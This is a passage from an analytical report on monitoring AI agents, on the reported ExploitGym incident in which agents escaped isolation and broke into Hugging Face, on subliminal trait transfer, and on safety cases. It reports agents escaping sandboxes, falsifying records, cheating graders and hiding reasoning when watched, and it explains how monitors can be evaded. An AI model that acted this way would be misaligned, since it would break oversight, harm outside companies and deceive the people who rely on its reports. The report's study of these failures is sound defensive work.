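where *n* is the number of actions, *h* the number of harmful ones, *c* the share of harmful actions caught and *f* the false-alarm rate. Here the share is 9 in 1,009, or just under 1%. At five minutes per alert, checking them all takes about 84 hours a day, which is full-time work for ten or eleven people.

| Situation | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Harmful actions missed | Hours of checking |
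|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 9 | 1,000 | 1 | 84 |
| Monitor catches every harmful action | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 84 |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 1 | 9 |
| Stricter rule: 60% caught, 0.01% false alarms | 6 | 100 | 4 | 9 |
| Second AI check passes on 90% of true and 1% of false alerts | 8.1 | 10 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Ten times as many actions of both kinds | 90 | 10,000 | 10 | 841 |

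The workload depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. A company can easily lower that rate by requiring stronger evidence before it raises an alert, but it then misses more real harm, as in the fourth row. Adding a second AI check appears to be a much better option, but that row is based on the assumption that the two systems make unrelated mistakes. This is as doubtful here as in AI code review if both systems use the same model.

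The example also treats each harmful action as a separate event. Breaking into a system usually takes an agent many steps, and the monitor has a chance to catch each one. If the monitor has an independent 90% chance of catching each of three steps, it misses all three only once in a thousand cases. Defenders lose this advantage when the monitor can't detect that kind of behaviour at all and so misses every step.

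A reviewer who has opened a hundred false alarms in a row will also find it hard to read the next alert carefully. Bainbridge made the same point about operators who watch machinery that rarely fails.

### Reading the chain of thought

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A chain-of-thought monitor is usually another AI model that reads this reasoning along with the actions. OpenAI's monitors look for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get round security controls.

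An agent's written reasoning is useful to a monitor because many actions are ambiguous. An agent that deletes a log file may be freeing disk space or hiding something. If it has just written that the log would reveal how it cheated, the monitor can raise an alert before the file is deleted.

Monitoring what a model writes as it reasons works only while the monitor can follow the reasoning and the reasoning includes the considerations that led to the model's actions. Agents that work together for days can develop their own vocabulary, and a monitor that doesn't know the terms may not recognise even a full admission of misconduct. A capable model may also work through some considerations without writing them down. If a developer trains a model by penalising reasoning that mentions cheating, the model may stop mentioning it and go on cheating.

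The two conditions combine in a simple product:

share caught = share of harmful acts that the reasoning reveals × share of those that the monitor recognises

If a model's reasoning reveals 95% of its harmful acts and the monitor recognises 90% of those, the monitor catches about 86% of the total. If a new model commits as many harmful acts but its reasoning reveals only half of them, the same monitor catches 45%. Alerts fall by almost half, and a manager could easily mistake that for better behaviour.

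OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has made this concern more pressing. According to Rodriguez (2026), its safety testers found that the model wrote down far less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. Rodriguez doesn't give the size of the drop, and the shorter reasoning could have left out only padding. But Astra's ability to solve problems without writing anything down had already raised doubts, and this finding adds to them.

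Developers can still compare a model's reasoning with a record of what it did, which proved useful in the best-documented monitoring failure so far.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI meant to keep the agents offline and apart from one another, but they found a way to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for ways to cheat on the test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on an improvised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files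 there, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

The breach was the third of four security failures within two months. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives enough dates to compare how quickly the company noticed and acted on each.

| Event | Began | OpenAI first noticed | OpenAI acted | Days from start to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents get onto the internet through an internal server | 26 May | Around the same time | 5 July | 40 |
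| Agents gain administrator control of that server | 26 June | 27 June | 5 July | 9 |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 |
| Agents take over an OpenAI research cluster | 19 July | 19 July | 19–20 July | 0–1 |

In the first two cases, most of OpenAI's delay came after someone had noticed a problem. In late May an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym test and the message board. They advised that the test could continue. Their decision is easier to understand because the agents had been assigned to hack, which makes a real attack harder to tell from the exercise.

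On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out the server, OpenAI took it offline and found how far the agents had got. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the incident didn't know that the message board was significant. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it knew about without understanding what the agents were using the server for. It rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

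No alert from the breach itself led OpenAI to discover it. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July about the separate attack on OpenAI's own systems prompted an investigation, which found stolen Hugging Face credentials on 20 July. OpenAI (2026) announced its agents' involvement on 21 July, one day after making the connection but ten days after the break-in began. The public did not learn of the message board until a conference talk on 5 August, 12 weeks after the first message.

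Even the fastest response gave the agents hours to act. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, some of which gave access to the monitoring tool's sensors. At 16:48, one of them created a new administrator account. Responders removed the agents' accounts and other footholds in the early hours of 20 July. By 23 July, they had reported that every workload using that family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July they found another copy still running.

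Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said the report showed that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

### What the agents' records contained

OpenAI already had most of the evidence it needed in the research model's training records. When it later searched them, it found that cheating and probing of its infrastructure had increased during training. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data, rose sharply. An alert rule that only counted incidents would not have detected this change.

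OpenAI could also have predicted where trouble was most likely. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and some may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that a model had solved. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join the board. Monitoring long attempts at unsolved tasks more closely would have covered most of the trouble with a fraction of the effort, though OpenAI knew this pattern only afterwards.

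The agents' reasoning was often explicit. One described attacking another company with a leaked credential as "arguably unauthorized". But few monitors covered this reasoning, because OpenAI had concentrated chain-of-thought monitoring on its staff's use of coding agents. It monitored research workloads less, even though it had switched off other safeguards there.

The record of actions was less trustworthy than the reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined, agents had falsified small parts of the record. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if the investigators' transcripts weren't the copies that the monitors use. In every case the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people, and they seemed to make no effort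 to disguise their reasoning. The chain of thought therefore revealed tampering that a reader of the actions alone might have missed. Agents trying to deceive human reviewers might disguise their reasoning too.

The outside investigation was valuable but narrow. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, read from more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. But OpenAI asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They did not examine the May incidents, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. CrowdStrike, a security firm hired by OpenAI, helped to validate key findings. Outsiders have therefore independently confirmed much of what the agents did, but the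 explanation of why the earlier warnings did not stop anyone comes from OpenAI.

METR has since called for fuller independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledges that an investigation could take weeks or months.

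### What developers say they now cover

After the breach, OpenAI extended chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and evaluation of its frontier models. It aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody responds to an alert.

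These targets address the failure seen in May and June, when people noticed a problem but the work continued. Whether they are fast enough depends on how early the first alert comes. On 11 July, agents first extracted data from Hugging Face and were sharing the company's live credentials with one another 26 minutes later. A notification half an hour after the first extraction would have come too late to prevent that. But the agents had been breaking rules for days by then, and OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

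That claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI already knew the details of the incident, and it had improved its monitors' ability to find this kind of behaviour for its retrospective searches. Success on the Hugging Face records is therefore weak evidence of how well the system would work on a different kind of failure, or on a model that writes down less.

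According to figures Anthropic published in September 2026, reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action there before the agent carries it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. A second system examines work after the fact and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people receive about 50 of the most serious.

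Anthropic needs automated reviewers because the second system flags too many transcripts for people to review. If people spent five minutes on each of the 100,000 transcripts flagged in a week, they would need more than 8,300 hours, or about 208 full-time staff. The 50 cases that reach people are manageable even at an hour each. But if 100 of the flagged transcripts were serious, people would see at most half of those. The arrangement's safety therefore depends heavily on how well the automated review ranks cases, and the published figures don't include its error rate.

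Blocking an action before it happens is a stronger safeguard than raising an alert afterwards, because it doesn't depend on how fast a person responds. But the block rate doesn't measure how well the monitor works, because the 21,000 blocked decisions might be nearly all of the harmful ones, a small part of them, or mostly harmless actions. The 100% figure also applies only to the most-used platform. OpenAI's trouble began in workloads outside its main monitoring effort, so a developer's less-used systems deserve at least as much attention.

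A developer could estimate its miss rate by planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitor catches. Even if the monitor catches all 100 planted actions, the true miss rate for that kind of action could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The exercise also covers only the kinds of harm its designers thought of, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. OpenAI is adding automated checks of whether its controls work, but neither company has published a miss rate that outsiders have verified.

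Outsiders may soon be able to check more. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to employees'. The evaluators could examine a random sample of the transcripts that the monitors passed as harmless, which is the most direct way to look for harmful behaviour that the monitors missed. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that OpenAI has promised to publish regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, and disclosed six cases on 16 September. Such reports are useful for learning from known failures, but they can include only behaviour that OpenAI has detected.

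Monitors also matter more as people intervene less often. From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session in Anthropic's internal coding work fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. A better agent should need fewer corrections, but people also checked what the agent was doing when they intervened, and monitors now have to do some of that checking.

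### When agents are easier to watch than people

The case for optimism is that a company can know far more about an agent's work than about an employee's. An employee can spend weeks at home planning to steal files, unseen by the company, while an agent does its planning on the company's computers and often writes it down. As the first section noted, a company can also watch agents continuously. It can record their internal activations, the numbers a model computes while working, and it has no equivalent record for employees.

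Investigators can also repeat an incident many times with an AI agent to see which change of circumstances would have prevented it, which they cannot do with a human employee. After the breach, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the standing instructions and software of the company's commercial product.

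Much of this advantage depends on someone or something interpreting the records. At ten seconds each, the agents' 70,000 messages and files would take one person about 194 hours to read, which is nearly five working weeks for about five days of activity. Reading them one at a time might not be enough either, because a request for a missing file looks harmless unless the reader knows that the agents were supposed to be unable to communicate. Anthropic says its after-the-fact monitoring can look for behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, which a monitor that judges each transcript separately would be poorly suited to do.

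For the part of the work that people do, there is a simple limit. The largest number of actions a team can monitor in a day is about

hours of checking × 60 / (minutes per alert × false-alarm rate)

With 80 hours of checking, five minutes per alert and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, reviewers can handle the false alarms from about 960,000 actions. Beyond that, the company has to leave alerts unread, hire more reviewers, find a more accurate monitor or let AI systems judge more of the alerts. AI judges can keep up with almost any volume, but people need a reliable way to check them, and a sample of 50 cases a week may not provide one.

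If the agents' activity grew eightfold in a year, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.0125% to keep the number of false alerts the same. The agents in the invented company from the start of this section would then take 80 harmful actions a day, and a monitor that still caught 90% of them would miss eight a day instead of one.

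## Securing successor models and checking what they inherit

If a monitor misses a harmful action by an AI agent during ordinary work, the company may lose one database or one password. If the agent was helping to build a successor model, the action can also change how that model behaves, and the company may then use that model to build another.

### From plan to internal use

Suppose a company wants its next model to handle research tasks that last several days. Staff agree on a plan and a computing budget. Engineers write the training code, assemble the data and start a long training run on text. In a later stage called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a reward signal scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The company then tests the model, and someone approves it for internal deployment (use within the company), often before any release.

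An earlier model can take part in every step. The table lists possible roles, and no company is known to use all of them.

| Step | An earlier model may write | It may choose | It may judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Summaries of past experiments | Ideas to try next | Which proposals look promising |
| Training code | Most of the code | Settings nobody specified | Whether a change passes review |
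| Data | Synthetic documents and worked answers | Which documents to keep | Which of two answers is better |
| Reward signals | Practice tasks and their checks | Which tasks to use | Whether an attempt earns a reward |
| Training run | Fixes for crashes | When to restart | Whether a fault is harmless |
| Tests | Test questions | Which odd results to pursue | The answers, and whether the model cheated |
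| Approval | A draft of the safety report | Which findings to include | How serious the remaining risks are |

Besides the grading and filtering described in the first section, models already write synthetic data and label preferences, according to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026).

Correcting a faulty reward signal doesn't undo what the model has already learned from it. That learned error is also harder to review than a mistake in training code, which stays in a file that someone can read later.

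### Protecting weights and training systems

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, so anyone who copies them has the model. A thief can run it without the developer's safeguards or train it further. If someone instead tampers with the model or the training system, the developer keeps using it without knowing it was altered.

The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, set out five levels of protection against theft in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the attackers a company should be able to stop.

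| Level | Attackers | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One hobbyist, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state cyber agencies in routine operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
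| 5 | The most capable agencies, on a top priority | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's advice included keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. It expected that reaching the fifth security level would take years of work and require help from national security agencies.

An agent that works on training code resembles an insider because the company has given it access. But it differs from the attackers RAND had in mind, because a company may run thousands of copies of it and some models have a specialist's hacking skills.

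After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strongly, tightened network restrictions, cut back permanent access rights and removed shared services that might be vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Meeting the new standards caused significant costs and delays, and in August many workloads for its Astra models were still paused pending a move to upgraded systems.

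The new restrictions soon failed once, in September, when an agent slipped through a gap in them and queried a public chatbot, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was training frontier models inside virtual machines on clusters cut off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. This is a demanding test if the models do their best, but a model that held back would make the barriers look stronger than they are.

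Cutting a cluster off from the internet makes theft harder for both outsiders and agents. It does less to prevent tampering by an agent whose job is to edit the training code, because that agent must have write access. One safeguard is to tie approval to an exact version of the code. In an Anthropic experiment described below, a monitor approved each training program before it ran, any later edit cancelled the approval, and the scoring system did not score unapproved programs.

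### Why clean source code may not be enough

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why reading source code may not reveal sabotage. He first altered a compiler so that, whenever it translated the program that checks passwords, it added a secret password of his own. Anyone who read the compiler's source code could have seen this, so he made a second alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source code and put both alterations into every new version. He then deleted both from the source, but the existing compiler kept adding them to new versions.

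The programmer David A. Wheeler later developed a test for this attack. An investigator translates the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to translate the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler bit for bit. An unexplained difference suggests sabotage.

AI developers can't easily copy this test, because two training runs rarely produce identical weights and a different model would write different training data. But they can still apply its principle of checking a tool with a second tool that isn't derived from the first.

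Thompson's attack needed a saboteur. A model might pass on a trait without anyone intending it.

### Traits that pass through data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls, for example, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything besides numbers, then trained a "student" on the rest. The student often came to name owls as its favourite animal. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student started from the same base model.

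Later studies disagree about how general subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that it depends on a form of training called LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. They found the strongest effect when the size of this addition, called its rank, was middling, and no effect when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the model's standing instructions. One student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the instructions matched the ones used in training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers removed the instructions.

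Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found instead that transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 examples from a teacher that favored cats, a student with a rank-1 addition named cats 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time. Both teams therefore found that full training on a small dataset transfers little. But Feng and colleagues also found that transfer grows with the number of different examples, and that full training needs orders of magnitude more of them. Frontier developers may have that much model-written data, though they would mix it with text from other sources, which should weaken any one teacher's influence.

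The effect is also absent from some models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports very little change in two Llama-3 students. It also describes a way to use the data alone to recover roughly what the teacher had been told, even where the student had learned nothing from that data. This could become a useful check on data from an untrusted model.

A preference for a favourite animal is harmless, so a study of unsafe habits is more relevant. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher agent to delete things when it could have archived or suspended them. The teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks, such as listing files. The researchers removed every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 word patterns, and trained a student model on the rest. On ambiguous tasks,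 such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student's first real action was destructive in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the model without this training.

The result varied between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8%. Part of the rise came from training on any teacher's plans, biased or not. A comparison group showed that this part disappeared once agents could investigate before acting, while the effect of the teacher's bias remained. The students were small models trained with LoRA, so the experiment doesn't establish how much of the habit would survive a frontier company's full training.

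The filter's rejection rate could also serve as a practical warning sign. In three runs, the filter kept only 64, 127 and 245 of 400 plans from the biased teachers, but at least 397 of 400 from the comparison teachers. Dang and colleagues note that an auditor who reads one example at a time can miss this. Developers could catch it by recording how much of each model's output their filters reject.

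Other work also suggests that filtering alone is weak. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a student model's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points after it trained on faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, and by almost as much when the text contradicted the preference. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that hidden traits also survive filtering in synthetic data for agents, but did not test reinforcement learning. Blocking a trait inside the teacher model worked better in one attempt. *A balloon effect* (2026) cut transfer by 46–52% by altering the internal components that write the trait into the output, but this result comes from one model and one pair of traits.

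Researchers also disagree about whether keeping a student close to its base model protects it from picking up traits. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a penalty on drifting from the base model, strongest early in training, substantially reduced the traits students picked up. Feng and colleagues found that several similar penalties made transfer stronger. The methods differ in details and timing, so both results may be right, but a developer can't assume a standard penalty is safe.

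A sounder defence is provenance, a record of where each piece of code and data came from. For model-written data, the record would name the model, its instructions and the filters the developer applied. If the developer later finds a fault in that model, it can trace which successors trained on the model's output. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests that the developer can also test the model for unwanted traits before using its data. The record's value depends on that test, because knowing which model wrote a dataset helps little if nobody knows what the model is like.

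The base-model condition offers some reassurance about successors trained from scratch, because they do not share their teacher's starting weights. However, some studies have found weak transfer between different base models. The risk is greater when a company uses one version of a model to produce data for another version built on the same base.

### When models grade models

A model that grades another model can make errors that inflate the other's score. Suppose a hypothetical grader accepts all true answers and also accepts false ones that sound confident. At first, the model being graded gives 80 true answers in 100 and five confident false ones, so it scores 85%. The developer then uses the same grader to reward the model in training, and the model learns to sound confident. It now gives 75 true answers and 20 confident false ones, so its score rises to 95% although its accuracy has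 fallen from 80% to 75%.

Another grader built on the same model would probably report the same improvement. A person could find the problem by checking a sample against reliable sources, and a program could find it by comparing the answers with a list of facts. A model from another company may also help, although models trained on much of the same internet text can share mistakes. The developer should keep at least one of these checks out of training so that the successor doesn't learn to pass it.

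An older or unrelated model is less likely to share the successor's faults, but it may be too weak to follow the successor's work. People are even more independent, but they are slow and may also be unable to follow the work.

### Whether small flaws compound

Misalignment is a model's tendency to act in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic worries that the rare cases seen today could build up over successive models, becoming more common and less well understood. It adds that people may be unable to build the tools needed to tell whether this is happening.

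A toy calculation shows how a small risk adds up. Suppose each new generation has a 2% chance of containing a serious flaw that nobody detects. If the chances are independent, then

chance of at least one flaw in ten generations = 1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

The 2% is invented, and the result changes with the other assumptions:

| Assumption | At least one of ten models flawed | Tenth model flawed |
|---|---|---|
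| Each flaw affects one model only | 18% | 2% |
| Every later model inherits the flaw | 18% | 18% |
| Later models inherit it, but each new generation brings a 50% chance of removing it | 18% | 4% |
| The same, with a 10% chance of removing it | 18% | 12% |
| Later models inherit it, and the chance of a new flaw rises by one point per generation | 49% | 49% |
| One shared blind spot affects either all ten models or none | 2% | 2% |

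If a company uses the same tests, grading model and data filters for every generation, they are likely to miss the same flaws in the tenth model as in the first, so the chances of a miss are no longer independent. In the last row, this lowers the chance of any flaw to 2%, because there is only one chance to miss a flaw instead of ten. But if a flaw is missed, all ten models have it, and comparing them with one another won't reveal it.

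Shared tools also make an inherited flaw harder to remove, which is the difference between the third and fourth rows. Anthropic's worry is closest to the fifth row, where each generation understands the next one less well and so introduces flaws more often.

Developers can also correct problems between generations of models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that its existing tests had missed but staff noticed while using a long-running model internally. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and restored limited access. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. Astra was less honest about what it had done and at times went ahead without asking permission.

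Both examples count against the idea that flaws must accumulate. They also show that a successor can be worse than its predecessor, and that existing tests do not always reveal this. OpenAI hopes to build further GPT-6 models on the same base as the cancelled model, so it needs to know whether the fault arose in the base or in later training.

### Evidence that AI can make successors safer

AI might also remove flaws faster than it introduces them. The best evidence comes from two Anthropic studies of automated alignment research, in which AI agents look for ways to make models behave as intended.

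The April 2026 study is the one in which agents closed 97% of a gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model, against 23% for two people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small public models as the teacher and the student. The teacher's judgements stood in for those of people supervising a system more capable than themselves. The score was

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

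where the best possible score is the one the student reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, recovering 97% of the gap means reaching 79.4%, while recovering 23% means reaching 64.6%.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each with its own vague starting direction, and shared results on a forum. Without separate directions, the copies settled on similar ideas and recovered almost three times as much as the two human researchers had. The researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods, so this compares a large automated search with a modest human effort.

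The agents developed their methods on judgements of chat answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The next best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They tried only one idea and used a simple scoring method, so this failed first attempt doesn't prove that such methods can't scale up.

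The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. Some worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose. Another noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher. Anthropic says it found and disqualified these entries. The researchers could still understand the agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. Wen and colleagues expect the agents' ideas to become harder to verify if agents are rewarded only for results.

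The August study came closer to building a safer successor. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten problems in small public models, including deception, flattery and made-up facts. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, running each one for about 30 minutes on one chip and comparing scores. The researchers rejected methods that damaged general ability and hid one test from the agents to check whether the improvement was real.

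The best methods closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a goal) of the gap to a perfect score. They also improved results on the hidden tests and on larger models, so it is unlikely that the agents had only learned to pass particular tests.

The comparison with people is less reliable. The 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' 85%, an average of the best result in each run, with an average of 20% for all the human proposals. The agents' advantage over the best human proposal was much smaller.

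In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet had most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 examples to close 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But that procedure has to prevent far more than ten kinds of failure, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that measured its success. The researchers did not check whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning.

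The study also shows how hard it is to keep judges independent. Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and looked for cheating afterwards. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of the agents that cheated had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer. If Opus 4.8 tends to overlook some kind of cheating, the true figure is higher. Chen and colleagues also warn that a researcher model trying harder to avoid detection could manipulate the tests.

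These results make correction between generations more plausible, at least for known failures with good tests. They are much weaker evidence that the undetected flaws in the toy calculation can be corrected, because agents can't work towards a better score on a problem nobody measures. Chen and colleagues also make this point, and they expect safety work to improve more slowly than capabilities when a failure appears only after an agent has worked for days, because each experiment then takes far longer.

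### A safety case before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. This matters for successor models because a model can do damage during training, as OpenAI's research models did in July.

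OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because models develop unexpected complexity as they become more capable.

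A fuller account of the guidelines comes from 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report in the Chinese financial press. The case has to cover three layers of protection:

| What the case must argue | Evidence the guidelines call for | How the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training won't teach the model to misbehave | Human and automated reviews of the data, better graders, repairs to faulty practice tasks, and checks on whether the model adapts to being tested | Agents that review the tasks may share the faults of the models that wrote them |
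| The model can't escape its workspace or damage other systems | Several layers of isolation, constant attempts to break them, and records of agents' work that nobody can alter | A stronger model may find a route the testers missed |
| Staff will notice misbehaviour and stop it | Monitors that catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automatic pause if nobody answers a serious alert in time | Success on known kinds says little about new ones |

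The case also has to allow for changes in the model during training. A case written in week one may describe a weaker system than the one in week six, so it would need limits, such as a capability score at which the run stops until staff have reviewed the case. The guidelines partly address this by covering runs already under way and by requiring a plan to pause every affected run if someone finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security hole.

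Once the case is ready, someone from another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report with a separate risk estimate. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors are to have enough access to verify its claims.

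Individual vetoes are a safeguard because a safety chief who is uneasy can use one without persuading the others. But the veto holders and the author of the dissenting report all work for the company that wants the model. OpenAI tries to offset this by holding the senior leader of each run responsible for its safety case and counting safety in performance reviews. Whether that is enough depends on how often someone uses the veto when a delay would be expensive. The writer thezvi doubts the plan is sufficient but thinks full implementation would leave the company "miles ahead" of current practice.

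In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

A company that pauses alone can fall behind its rivals. According to an AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has since proposed common thresholds at which every developer would have to prove its safeguards before going further. The company wants the first check to measure how well people can monitor a model, but has not said where the threshold should be or what a developer would have to do to pass.

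## Governments' technical capacity to test AI systems

OpenAI proposes that every developer be required to prove its safeguards before going further. Someone outside the company would then have to judge the proof. Several governments already have bodies that test AI models and could do some of this work. These bodies differ widely in which models they can access, how long they can test them and what they may publish.

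### What a state tester needs

A testing body needs six things, and more of one seldom makes up for a lack of another. For example, money can't buy access to a model that the developer refuses to share.

| Resource | What is hard to establish without it |
|---|---|
| Skilled staff | Whether a low score reflects a weak model or a badly built test |
| Money | How a model compares with human experts, whose time is expensive |
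| Computing power | How often a model does something rare, or what many copies can do together |
| Model access | What the model can do without its filters, and how it reasons before it acts |
| Time before release | Whether there is a problem while the developer can still easily fix it |
| Independence | Whether outsiders should believe a reassuring result |

Computing power limits how many times a body can repeat a test. If a model does nothing harmful in a series of independent runs, then, at 95% confidence,

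highest plausible rate of harm ≈ 3 / number of runs

At an invented cost of $200 a run, the evaluators' budget determines how much reassurance they can give:

| Spending | Runs without harm | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 100 | 3% |
| $200,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| $2 million | 10,000 | 0.03% |

If each of the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform did one comparable task a day, even a 0.3% rate would mean 90 harmful incidents daily. People also have to read the records, and at half an hour each, 1,000 records would take three people a month.

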